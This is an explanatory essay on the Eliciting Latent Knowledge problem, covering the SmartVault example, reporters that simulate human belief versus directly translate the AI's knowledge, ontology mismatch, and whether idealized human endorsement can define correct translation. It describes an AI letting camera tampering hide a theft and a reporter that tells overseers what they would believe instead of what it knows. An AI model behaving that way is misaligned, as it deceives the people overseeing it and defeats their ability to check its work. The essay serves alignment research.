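# Whether Human Gullibility Undermines Idealized Standards for Translating What an AI Knows

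## Asking an AI what it knows when its world model differs from ours

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and most of its vocabulary. The paper was written for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make powerful AI systems act as people intend.

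An AI that predicts events well represents them internally using a set of concepts and relations, which researchers call its world model or ontology. People have world models too, and the two may not match. Where they differ, an AI that answers a question in English has to translate from its model into ours. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement from the Alignment Research Center, identifies this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Addressing it requires a standard for what makes a translation correct.

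### The SmartVault

The standard example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. Its sensors and actuators can work together in too many ways for a person to operate them well, so the owners leave the job to an AI. The AI's central component is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge which outcomes look good. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI then searches for the actions whose predicted videos score highest under that model.

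Under this arrangement, people have to understand only the video at the end of a plan, not the plan itself. The video can show a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, because a fake has replaced it, or because something has happened to the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for outsiders, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI may allow this without being fooled, because training rewarded whatever earned a good rating, and a plan that lets the trick succeed earns one.

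More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because they disliked the idea of owners continually adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system. They pointed out that the predictor already contains the missing information. To correctly predict a reassuring picture after the camera has stopped showing the room, it must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the theft. They did not formally define knowledge, but they gave informal signs of it, such as an internal feature that reliably correlates with the fact and helps the system do its job.

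Studies of language models lend this premise some support. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a model's hidden states predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. Such results suggest that a system can hold information its answers do not express. They do not settle whether anyone can extract this information when there is no independent way to check it.

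### Two ways of answering

The obvious approach is to ask the AI what it knows. Christiano and colleagues imagined adding a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions in human language from the AI's internal state. It is a second output attached to the predictor, and it draws on what the predictor has worked out about the situation. Its builders train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens, and hope it will keep answering honestly when the plans become too complicated to follow.

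Two different reporters would pass that training. A direct translator maps what the predictor's world model represents into human concepts. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. Christiano and colleagues described this as the difference between what a human *should* believe and what a human *would* believe.

Suppose the thief has taped up the photograph and left with the diamond, and the owners ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The direct translator answers no. The human simulator answers yes, because a person watching the screen would see a diamond. Both give the right answer when the diamond is safe or when the camera plainly shows the theft. They disagree only when the evidence has misled people, which is when the owners most need the answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for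 proposed solutions, makes the same point with two worlds in which the footage is identical but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, so a human simulator has to give the same answers in both.

The builders therefore cannot tell from easy cases which reporter they have. Christiano has written both reporters as mathematical functions, but the difference between them does not depend on the notation.

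Simulating a cleverer person would not close the gap, because more careful reasoning with the same concepts does not supply a missing concept. Christiano and colleagues considered a person who could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera and checked every one. A reporter that simulated this person would catch many more thefts. It would still miss an attack that exploited some fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the relevant physics.

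More data does not always give a person the knowledge an AI has. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera and laser range readings to a human operator. The operator receives everything the drone receives but cannot interpret the laser points, so the drone may have far better estimates of the size and distance of the objects around it.

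### When the concepts do not line up

A person's world model might have a single entry for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead record what is at each position (x, y, z), as in an example from Christiano and colleagues. Translation is easy in this case because one can search the positions for the diamond and check which of the person's options includes its location.

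Suppose the predictor tracks only particles and has no label for diamonds. The reporter then needs one rule for which arrangements of carbon atoms count as a diamond, and another for which of them counts as *this* diamond. The predictor may track every atom of the stone correctly and still have no simple equivalent of the word "diamond" in the owner's question. This is ontology mismatch, where an AI's concepts do not correspond simply to human ones.

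Christiano's earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, works through simpler cases. If a person thinks in rigid objects and an AI thinks in small parts that can join and separate, the AI can't just look up the number of objects in a bag. Nor can it just look up the number of trees in a garden if it sorts plants differently. Translation also loses information. An AI may represent which bacteria live where, but if the person has only the concept of being sick, a correct answer in the person's terms will leave out the bacteria.

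*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) predates the vault example and is the first write-up of the problem that Christiano and colleagues knew of. It is about an agent whose goals are defined in one model of the world and who then adopts another model. It proposes mapping each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, choosing the mapping so that both models make similar predictions about what the agent will sense.

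How far human and machine concepts will diverge is an open question. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people should expect to need new words. Chess grandmasters follow one another's play through shared concepts such as forks and pins, and the paper argues that understanding AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI, will take a similar vocabulary that nobody has yet built. *Natural Latents* (2025) offers a more hopeful view. It gives mathematical conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's, and treats the everyday success of language as evidence that concepts tend to converge. That evidence is strongest for familiar things, and the proof does not show that a given AI meets the conditions. Christiano and colleagues were least worried about tidy mismatches, such as when one model uses objects and the other uses atoms, and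 more worried about AI systems whose inner workings match nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction.

They also admitted that they could not say precisely what a direct translator should do, or even why to expect one to exist. Their intuition was that both world models predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so a translator could go from the AI's model to reality and from there to the human model. *Core assumptions of ELK* argues that "diamond" has to be a natural concept for the predictor as well as for people. Otherwise there may be no natural difference, from the human side, between translating and simulating, and anyone defining the direct translator would already need all of the predictor's knowledge. Friedl and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their formal treatment by assuming that the AI and its developers share one set of variables. They ask, without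 answering, what it would mean to reply honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's own world model.

### True, faithful, plausible, endorsed

An answer from a reporter can be good in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

Whether an AI's answer is true depends only on the world. The answer is faithful if it matches what the model internally represents or, for an explanation, how the model reached its output. Friedl and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between truthful and honest answers. They define an honest answer as one that gives whatever value the AI considers most probable, so an AI can be honest and mistaken.

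An AI's answer can be plausible without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and they complain that researchers often confuse it with faithfulness, which is how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing explanation that misreports the reasoning may then be the worst case. The same worry applies to newer tools, such as the systems discussed in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which describe a model's internal state in ordinary text. A description of the model as deciding to soften bad news sounds reasonable but could still be unfaithful.

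Plausibility depends on the audience. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may persuade a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Actual endorsement is what real people accept with the time, knowledge and help they have. Experiments have found that people often accept convincing explanations of wrong answers.

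Idealized endorsement is what people would accept after learning the AI's world model and reflecting well. The idea comes partly from the 2021 work on ELK, in which Christiano and colleagues suggested that if people could study the predictor's model directly, perhaps for years, the right correspondence with their own concepts might "click into place". They did not expect anyone to have time to do this in practice. On this reading, idealized endorsement defines what makes an answer correct, even if nobody can use it as a test. It also sidesteps Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that humans cannot judge whether an interpretation is faithful, since people who understood the model would not need the interpretation. The idealized judge understands the model by definition.

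A small change to the vault story shows how these properties can differ. In this version, a thief plans to swap the diamond for a convincing fake but gives up and leaves the real one in place, while the predictor's world model represents the swap as done. "The diamond is still there" is then true, and plausible to anyone watching the screen, but unfaithful to the predictor. The faithful translation is "The diamond is gone", which is false and looks implausible on camera, but which someone who had learned the predictor's world model would endorse as correct. Faithfulness and idealized endorsement would differ only if a judge learned the model, reflected well and still got the translation wrong.

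Defenders of the idealized standard hold that it defines a correct translation, so the mistakes of hurried or uninformed people show only that those people fall short of it. Sceptics reply that any judges we could assemble would have the same weakness for a convincing story, so no achievable process could apply the standard.

### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues limited themselves to what they called narrow questions, which already mean something to the person asking and would have unambiguous answers for someone who understood what was happening. One example is whether a thief quickly swapped the diamond for a fake and ran off with the original. They did not ask a reporter to settle questions that aren't narrow, such as whether it is still the same diamond after someone has replaced its carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

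A single topic can include both questions with clear answers and questions whose answers are debatable. Suppose an AI models the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks it why the chair in front of her looks just like the one she sat in a minute ago. If somebody replaced that chair bit by bit during the minute, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but it would still be plainly wrong to tell her that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Questions about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, are harder to sort this way because the concept is too poor to support many unambiguous statements.

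"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that narrow answers might be enough for safety. If people can find out whether they are alive, well and free to think, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. Restricting the dispute over idealized endorsement to narrow questions means that a judge who answers wrongly cannot blame the vagueness of words.

It also leaves out a kind of deception that matters to the idealized judge. Christiano and colleagues describe a ten-second advertisement, chosen with great skill, that leads a viewer to decide five years later that making paperclips is a wonderful use of a life. The viewer would notice nothing wrong during those five years. The researchers did not expect narrow questions to expose this sort of manipulation, and proposed instead to compare the viewer's conclusions with those the same person would have reached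 after seeing other advertisements.

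## What a judge would have to know to recognise a correct translation

An "idealized" judge could be either a perfect reasoner or an informed judge. A perfect reasoner keeps the concepts people have now but never overlooks a possibility or gets a probability wrong. An informed judge reasons well and has also learned the AI's world model. What people would think "on reflection" could mean the view of either one. In the SmartVault example, the two can give opposite answers to the same question, and only the informed judge fits the standard of idealized endorsement.

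### Two world models and a map between them

Christiano put the difference in mathematical form in 2021, giving a person's world model four parts, W = (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of possible histories of the world, for example all the ways some solid objects might move. P gives each history a probability, which reflects how things probably start out (cars on the road, fish in the ocean) and how they tend to change. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O gives the observation each history would produce.

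The AI has a model of the same form, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). The two models share only Ω. The person and the AI can watch the same video but describe what produced it in completely different terms.

Replies in ordinary language come from the human model. A function called Answer takes a question and a probability distribution over human histories, and returns a reply in words. If the question is whether there is a cat in the room, the reply might be that one was there until recently but has probably left. Answer cannot take the AI's histories as input, so a map c first converts each AI history s′ to the human history that describes the same events.

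There are then two ways to answer a question q after seeing a video ω:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer computes how probable each history in the human's model is, given the video, and answers accordingly. IntendedAnswer does the same inference in the AI's model, then uses c to translate the result into the human's model. These functions formalize the human simulator and the direct translator, respectively.

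Christiano calls the person in HumanAnswer idealized because no real person can do this inference exactly. But the AI is not supposed to copy this perfect reasoner's answers.

An AI can reach the same wrong answers by a less obvious route. It does all its inference in its own model and then translates with an indirect map, d, in place of c:

d(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The indirect map, d, takes an AI history, generates the video it would produce, and finds the human histories that would explain that video. If a real cat is on camera, c and d agree. If a hacker has made the camera show a cat, c gives "hacked camera", but d gives "cat" because a real cat would produce the same video.

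Christiano noticed that the indirect map, d, changes abruptly near such cases. Histories with a perfect hack are very similar to histories with a slightly botched one, where the tampering is visible in the picture. But d sends the botched hacks to "hacked camera" and the perfect one to "cat", while c sends them all to "hacked camera". Such jumps might help to tell the maps apart, but Christiano could not turn the idea into a working method. It is hard to learn which of the AI's histories are similar without already having a way to translate them.

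### What perfect reasoning gets from a clean video

Suppose the vault's owner considers three histories possible. Before watching anything, she gives a 98.9% chance that the diamond stays safe, a 1% chance that a thief takes it on camera, and a 0.1% chance that a thief takes it and leaves no visible trace. The video then shows nothing wrong. This rules out the theft on camera, and a perfect reasoner would divide what remains:

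98.9 / (98.9 + 0.1) ≈ 99.9%

HumanAnswer therefore says that the diamond is almost certainly there.

The AI knows that certain changes in temperature and voltage make a memory chip in the camera keep supplying old frames, and that the vault has just carried out a series of actions that causes those changes. It would expect a clean video whether or not anyone took the diamond, so the video is very weak evidence. From everything else it knows, it assigns 95% probability to histories in which the diamond is gone and 5% to histories in which it is still there. The map c takes the histories in the 95% to "a thief takes it and leaves no visible trace", and IntendedAnswer outputs that the diamond is probably gone.

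More reflection would not help the owner. She can see the list of actions too, but nothing in her world model connects those actions with the camera's memory, so she will arrive at 99.9% however often she checks her work. A nervous owner who overestimated hidden thefts would come closer to the truth, though for no good reason. An owner who remembered that the AI picks plans for how their videos look could sensibly raise her 0.1% estimate of the chance of theft, but she would have to raise it for every clean video because she still could not tell which ones hid a theft.

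The correct answer uses no new concepts, since her model already includes the possibility of undetected theft. She needs the AI's knowledge only to get the probability right. Learning W′ would give her that knowledge, but she would also need c. Someone who knew only W′ could predict videos as well as the AI does and still not know which histories in W′ contain a diamond. An informed judge has to keep both models in mind and understand how they correspond.

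Such a judge might also object to an answer that c translates correctly. Christiano imagined an AI that builds tiny machines capable of overpowering people. If the human model cannot represent the machines, c leaves them out, and the translated history may show people firmly in control. A judge who knew about the machines from learning the AI's model would be unlikely to endorse that history. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but later decided, without much confidence, that it was probably manageable, because an event people cannot understand matters to them only through consequences they can understand.

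### Building a better judge

Christiano and colleagues worked towards the informed judge in stages, as they looked for people who could give the reporter better training answers. Their method was a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker tries to describe an AI that would defeat it. The breaker's AI only has to be possible, not likely. For simplicity, they treated both world models as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables (nodes) with arrows showing which variables depend on which.

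The builder's first improvement is to have a person operate the vault's controls and try to fool other people, then use the operator's account of what happened. The operator knows which trick to look for. For example, someone who has encrypted a message knows what it says, while an equally clever onlooker might take exponentially long to work it out.

But the operator invented the trick using human concepts and could explain it to the onlooker, so a reporter that simulated the perfect reasoner would find it too. Both this reporter and a direct translator would go wrong only when the predictor itself had missed the trick, so training on the operator's answers would not favour the direct translator. The operator's answers also don't help with attacks like the one on the memory chip, because a human operator who set off that fault would probably have done so by accident and would be as surprised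 as everyone else.

The builder next proposes giving the operator new concepts. People improve their world models by reading, arguing and running experiments, all of which Christiano and colleagues called "doing science", and AI assistants could speed this up. The researchers assumed, for the sake of argument, that the assistants would be honest and explain things as well as they could. An owner who had learned about memory chips from them would judge the example above correctly.

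The trouble is the amount of computation required. Training by gradient descent adjusts a neural network's parameters in many small steps that reduce its errors. Those steps don't resemble the way people learn, so knowledge that is easy to acquire one way may be hard to acquire the other. Christiano and colleagues compared a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They thought the system that could explain folding might well take much more computation to train.

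They wanted a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the same AI with no safeguards, so that developers would have little incentive to go without it. With so little extra computation, the assistants might not be able to teach the owner everything the vault's AI knows, and the AI could use the knowledge she lacked to tamper with the sensors. The researchers called this plausible but not certain, since somebody might still show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. The objection also applies only when computation and time are limited. An owner with unlimited amounts of both would learn everything the AI knows, so a definition of correctness could still rely on her judgment.

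If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, people might use it to choose their concepts. This is roughly the idea of imitative generalization, a speculative technique that searches through possible changes to a person's world model. A trained system estimates what the person, with AI help, would predict after making each change. The search then picks the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes the person finds improbable. The vault's owner adopts that change, uses the new world model to run the vault, and answers questions about what happened.

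This works only if words like "diamond" and "robber" keep their meanings through the change. Ideally the owner would gain new nodes for transistors and keep her old ones for everyday objects. But the search selects for prediction, and the model that predicts best may have no node for diamonds. She could then forecast every pixel of the video yet be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues add in a footnote that the nodes might also stay while their meanings change, which they consider just as bad, or worse if she doesn't notice. She would then sincerely report that the diamond is safe while meaning something else by "diamond".

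The person giving that wrong answer has learned the best available model, and nobody has deceived them. An idealized standard must therefore require judges to remember what they meant by their questions as well as learn the AI's world model.

### Recognising the right correspondence

Christiano and colleagues did not think this left them stuck, because understanding a finished model may be much easier than discovering it. They imagined that aliens are simulating our universe and hand us the code, a computer that can run it, and the program that turns the simulation into video of us walking around and talking. Human science might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the simulation's rules from inside it. With the code running, scientists might work out within a few years which parts of it correspond to chairs and people. The hope that the right correspondence would "click into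 place" rests on this comparison.

There is some reason to expect this, because people could watch the simulation run and check a proposed correspondence against many scenes, and a wrong one should need more and more exceptions. But agreement with known answers would not be enough. In a very large model, words can be matched with parts in an enormous number of ways, and some of these will make all the owner's past answers true even though "diamond" is matched with something unrelated to diamonds. To rule these out, a judge would have to look at what each part does in the model's predictions. A feeling that everything fits is weaker evidence, because a plausible but unfaithful translation can also produce it.

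Christiano and colleagues wanted to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model that a breaker might propose, rather than just say that people might easily recognise it. Nobody would probably have time to carry out the procedure, so they wanted only to convince themselves that a team of people could do it with enough time. They hoped to then aim training at whatever such a team would find.

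A procedure can be useful in this way even if nobody ever runs it. The result of perfect play in chess is well defined because a finite search through all possible games would settle it, even though the search would take far too long to finish. Every step of that search is specified, but the ELK procedure lacks the step at which people decide that a correspondence is correct, and the 2021 paper does not supply it. Its discussion of better judges ends "back to square one", with people and their assistants wondering how to ask a model that predicts very well about diamonds. The paper then turns to other ways of favouring the direct translator, such as penalties for complicated reporters.

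In an appendix on what it means for a model to know something, Christiano and colleagues wrote that, until someone has a formal definition, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". The people judging are researchers who have invented an example, can see how its predictor works, and want to decide whether it knew better than the answer it gave. The remark is therefore not a theory of correct translation, though it sounds like one out of context. Christiano and colleagues offer some informal signs of knowledge to help these researchers decide: the question should plainly be about the outside world, and the AI should be able to predict how people would use the relevant words, even in hypothetical cases. They thought existing methods failed so clearly in their examples that the lack of a definition made little difference.

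The paper's formal goal is an AI that never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. The paper does not define a correct answer as the one ideal judges would endorse, and its idea of direct translation by way of reality involves no judge. It does suggest that people who understand what is happening might one day recognise the right correspondence, and it describes a narrow question as one whose answer would be unambiguous to them. Defining correctness by their endorsement goes further, and works only if well-informed people would all endorse the same answer.

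### Whether informed judges would agree

*Robert Miles's Shortform* (Miles, 2022) gives an argument that came out of conversations with Alex Flint and other alignment researchers. It was originally offered as a reason to doubt that ELK could avoid the problem of teaching human values to an AI. The hope was to teach the AI human concepts using only objective questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. People would then learn the facts about a proposed plan and use their own values to decide whether to go ahead.

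But Miles argued that some plans will lead to situations so strange that existing concepts break down. People then revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. Answers to objective questions leave out what people care about by design, so an AI could learn everyone's present concepts perfectly and still be unable to predict how people would extend them.

Everyday concepts depend partly on people's purposes. *What's a good ontology?* (2015), a blog post, notes that the Japanese word *ao* covers both blue and green, and that 17th-century English speakers thought of lavender as blue. People may have more use for colour words once they have bright synthetic dyes. According to the post, a concept is objectively better or worse only relative to a goal, and people's goals depend on the concepts they already have.

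Flint gave an example from a paragliding event where the organisers tracked which pilots had licences. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without the local licence. The organisers could have adjusted their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their goals.

In a harder example from Flint, surgeons turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs all work, but it will starve because it can no longer live on any food found on Earth. It is unclear whether the dog counts as healthy. If the surgeons did the same to the diamond, nobody would hesitate to say that there was still a diamond in the vault. The cases differ because of what people want from dogs and from diamonds.

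Flint and some collaborators tried to develop the argument into a proof that no automatic method could do this safely. They imagined a method that starts from cases people can judge and always produces a reporter whose "yes" answers are all correct and include at least one new case. They could then add the new case to the original ones and run the method again. If this could go on indefinitely, a small set of objective answers would eventually settle every case, including those where people would have to consult their values. They found that hard to believe, but they did not derive a contradiction.

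Critics replied that repeating the process cannot extract information that the original answers did not contain. Flint agreed, but said that how much they contained was still an open question. Other critics argued that the set of cases had quietly grown from those where the question has a clear answer to include those where it does not. A reporter could answer the clear cases and call the rest ambiguous, and the AI could stick to plans for which the answer is a clear yes.

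Flint answered that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of human values, since mirror-imaging would kill a dog but make no difference to a diamond. One critic suggested that the reporter could decline to answer whenever features that had always occurred together no longer did, as with experience and a licence in the visiting pilot's case. Flint thought something like this was needed but doubted that a reporter would learn on its own where to apply it. A blanket ban on unusual plans would be safer, but it would put the AI at a disadvantage against less careful competitors.

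Most of this exchange is about a machine that learns from examples, but an idealized judge is a person who already has values, so nobody needs to infer them from a dataset. The problem for the standard is that judges' values differ. Two people might learn the AI's world model equally well and think about it equally carefully, yet extend the word "healthy" differently. There would then be two maps from the AI's histories to human ones, and a fully informed judge would endorse each.

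Asking only narrow questions removes much of this disagreement. Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI that makes a strawberry on a plate from scratch. People could argue about whether it is really a strawberry, but they can avoid the argument by asking where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a time before the AI had done anything unusual. The manufactured one has no such history, and informed judges would agree about that whatever they called it.

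The same approach works for the dog, whose owner can ask whether it will be able to eat even though she may not know what to say about its health. Flint accepted that ordinary questions would expose the plan if anyone thought to ask them. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to ask, but a judge who had learned the AI's world model would, because the model includes what will happen at the dog's next meal.

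Changing the question helps less when the concept itself is defective. Suppose ten people fall ill after a party, and their only explanation for such outbreaks is miasma. Christiano and colleagues would want an AI that knows about viruses to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern of illness that people use the word to explain. If someone had poisoned the guests, the AI should instead say that miasma was not the cause. A judge who had learned about viruses might accept both answers. Another who knew just as much might reject the first on the grounds that there is no such thing as miasma. Christiano and colleagues regarded cases like this as philosophical problems.

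## Whether human gullibility bears on the standard or only on its use

Defenders and sceptics of idealized endorsement often agree that readers fall for convincing, inaccurate explanations of what a model did, but they disagree about what follows from this.

The defender argues:

1. An answer is correct if and only if people would endorse it after learning the AI's world model and reflecting well.
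2. The people who fell for unfaithful explanations had not learned the AI's world model, or had not reflected well.
3. What people do when they fail to meet a condition cannot refute a claim about what they would do if they met it.
4. So these people's mistakes do not refute the standard.

The sceptic argues:

1. A standard can guide the training of an AI only if developers can obtain verdicts that follow it.
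2. If the standard is idealized endorsement, those verdicts have to come from judges whose endorsement tracks faithfulness, meaning that they endorse faithful explanations clearly more often than unfaithful ones.
3. No achievable process produces such judges.
4. So idealized endorsement cannot guide training.

Both arguments could be sound, because the defender's is about what correctness is and the sceptic's is about what developers can do. Someone could consistently hold that fully informed people would recognise the right answer about the diamond and that nobody will ever train a reporter to that standard. Similarly, the number of people alive at noon on a given day in 1500 has an exact value, though no one can find it out.

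Each argument also has a premise that needs more support than it usually gets. The defender claims that the people who were fooled had not met the conditions. That is plainly true of someone who skimmed an explanation on a screen, but much harder to defend about someone who had studied a model for years, could run it and take it apart, and still endorsed a wrong translation. The defender could say that this person had not really learned the model, but would need some reason besides the mistake itself.

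The sceptic claims that *no* process would work, but experiments can test only some processes. How strongly the results support the sceptic depends on how varied the tested processes were and whether they failed for a reason that would also affect better ones. Developers might also get some of their guidance from sources other than verdicts, such as the penalties on complicated reporters that Christiano and colleagues considered.

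### Correct answers, tests and training signals

Arguments about gullibility often fail to separate three questions: what makes an answer correct, how anyone could tell, and what signal the model receives in training. Suppose a reporter says that the diamond is on the pedestal. Whether this answer is faithful depends on what the predictor represents and how that relates to the owner's word "diamond". Researchers might test this by altering the part of the predictor that seems to represent the diamond and seeing which predictions change. But the training algorithm receives only a "yes" or "no" from an evaluator who watched a short video.

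Gullibility damages the training signal, because an evaluator who falls for a trick puts a wrong label in the training data. It also damages the test if the test consists of asking people. It can affect the criterion, meaning what makes an answer correct, only if the criterion refers to people's reactions. Idealized endorsement does refer to them, so its defender cannot simply reply that facts don't depend on opinions.

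The phrase "no realizable training process" is also ambiguous between two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that no course of study, with whatever tools and assistants, would make people reliable judges of faithfulness. The second is that no way of training a model on people's judgements would produce a faithful reporter.

If 101 people judge each translation, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then the majority is right about 98% of the time, and developers could train on its verdict. Taking the majority's verdict would not help with systematic errors. If the same camera trick fools all 101 people, the majority's verdict is wrong, and a model can learn to predict the mistake.

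Even if a course taught human judges to label every training case correctly, a model trained on their labels could still be a human simulator, because a human simulator gives the same answers as a direct translator wherever people are right. Showing that people can become excellent judges would therefore not show that training on their verdicts works.

### The dilemma about ideal conditions

The standard has the form:

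A translation T is correct if and only if judges in conditions C would endorse T.

Suppose C is a list of specific conditions: the judges get five years, full access to the predictor, the ability to run it on any scenario they like, and assistants who answer their questions. Specifying C this way yields a definite claim about people, and experiments bear on it. Nobody is likely to run the five-year version, but researchers could build a small model whose workings they know, give people a month with it, and count how often they endorse an unfaithful description. If people with more time and better tools did no better than people with less, that would be evidence that the full list is not enough either. The defender could not dismiss the result by saying that the subjects lacked the right conditions, because the experiment would have varied those conditions.

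Suppose instead that C is "whatever makes the judge right". No experiment could then count against the standard, because anyone who gave a wrong answer must have lacked C. But the standard would then mean only that a translation is correct if judges who are right about it would endorse it, which is equally true of any claim, such as one about the distance to the Moon. Nobody could use such a standard to plan a course for judges or to choose a training signal.

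The usual wording makes the two versions easy to confuse. "Learning the AI's world model" sounds like an item on a list, but "learn" normally implies success. If learning the model includes finding out which parts correspond to diamonds, anyone who gets that wrong has not learned it. "Reflecting well" has the same problem, since a defender can always take a wrong conclusion as proof that the reflection was poor.

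A reader of a 2021 post by Christiano made a related complaint. The post contrasted what a human would answer with "the real answer". The reader called this contrast "massively underspecified" because Christiano offered no way to tell real answers from fake ones. The reader also doubted that there is any real answer beyond what is useful for some purpose. Because people choose the purposes, any "real" answer would ultimately be a human one.

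Christiano agreed that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly. But everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated, and Christiano thought this was enough to show that answering honestly differs from saying what a human would say. In Christiano's example, an AI reports that no one entered a data centre when an intruder had got in, taken control of the drives holding the surveillance logs and removed every trace of the visit. The reader replied with a case in which the visitor was authorised to be there. If the question is about a security breach, "no one entered" might then be a reasonable answer.

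Christiano's answer handles the case of the intruder, because "no one entered" is incorrect on any sensible reading of the question. The case of the authorised visitor depends on what the questioner meant, which she could clarify by asking a more exact question. So the lack of a definition leaves some answers open, but far from all of them.

It does not remove the dilemma, though, which philosophers had already encountered in arguments about meaning, colour and reasoning that were unrelated to AI.

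### Kripke and Boghossian on ideal speakers

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "+". Suppose she has never added a number as large as 57. Her past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an invented function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. She now says that 68 + 57 is 125. Kripke wanted to know what fact about her makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer given what she meant.

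The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections to the natural suggestion that she means addition because she is disposed to give sums as answers: finitude, systematic errors and normativity. Her dispositions are finite, while addition covers numbers too long for her to read in a lifetime. If she regularly forgets to carry, her dispositions include those errors too. And her dispositions determine what she *will* say, which may not be what she *should* say given what she means. Christiano and colleagues similarly separated what a human should believe from what a human would believe.

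The obvious repair is to ask what she would say under ideal conditions, with unlimited memory and no slips. Kripke replied that if we describe those conditions physically, say by supposing that her head is stuffed with extra brain matter, we have no idea how she would use "+". We could instead stipulate that she has whatever she needs to carry out her intentions, but this assumes that she already intends to add, which is what the account was meant to explain.

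Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate, thought Kripke had rejected the appeal to idealized conditions too quickly. Some claims about what a thing would do under idealized conditions are legitimate even though nobody has a general account of which ones are. Boghossian held that Kripke needed to show that the idealizations required here are not legitimate, and that he had done little more than remark that "a little experimentation will reveal the futility of such an effort".

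This helps a developer much less than it helps the defender of idealized endorsement. The defender needs only that there is some fact about what informed judges would say, but the developer has to know what they would say. Also, nobody has ever observed a person who has spent years absorbing an AI's concepts, just as nobody has observed Kripke's person with the enlarged brain.

Boghossian supplied the argument that Kripke had left out. People call horses "horse", but on a dark night they will also call some cows "horse". If the word meant whatever people are disposed to apply it to, it would mean "horse or cow". Appealing to the whole community doesn't help, because a cow that looks enough like a horse to fool one person could fool "17,000 people just like me". Boghossian suggests that magicians depend on the same fact. Adding more judges to a panel would therefore not make it harder to fool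 with a good trick.

Some philosophers therefore count only what people say under optimal conditions, O, which have to satisfy

O → (S judges that x is R → x is R)

The conditions O have to rule out mistakes, so that a person who judges under them that something is a horse is never wrong. They also have to be described without mentioning beliefs or meanings, because the theory is supposed to explain what those are. Boghossian argued that no description can meet both requirements.

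Almost any belief can depend on almost any other. In Boghossian's example, Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and takes it for a magpie. He may think that magpies look like that, or that there are no other birds nearby. Or he may believe that whatever the Pope says is true and that the Pope has called this bird a magpie. There may be infinitely many sets of beliefs that would lead him to the same mistake. O has to exclude all of them, and excluding a belief requires being able to say what it is about.

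The defender can reasonably reply that a standard for translation doesn't have to explain belief and meaning from scratch. It can take them for granted and require, for example, that judges have no false beliefs about memory chips. Boghossian later described the 1989 paper as arguing that facts about the content of thoughts resist reduction to purely natural facts, and the defender isn't attempting such a reduction. The original question is also still open. In a pair of papers by Weir and Miller, Weir tries to restore the credibility of dispositional accounts.

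The problem that the list of conditions never ends does carry over. Suppose the vault's owner has learned everything about the predictor, including how it represents the fault in the camera's memory. She also wrongly believes that her assistants have shown her the part of the predictor that stands for the diamond, when that part stands for the picture of the diamond. She will endorse "the diamond is still there". We could add a condition about the assistants, but then some other false belief might mislead her. The only short phrase that excludes all such beliefs is "no belief that would lead her astray", which means the same as "whatever makes the judge right".

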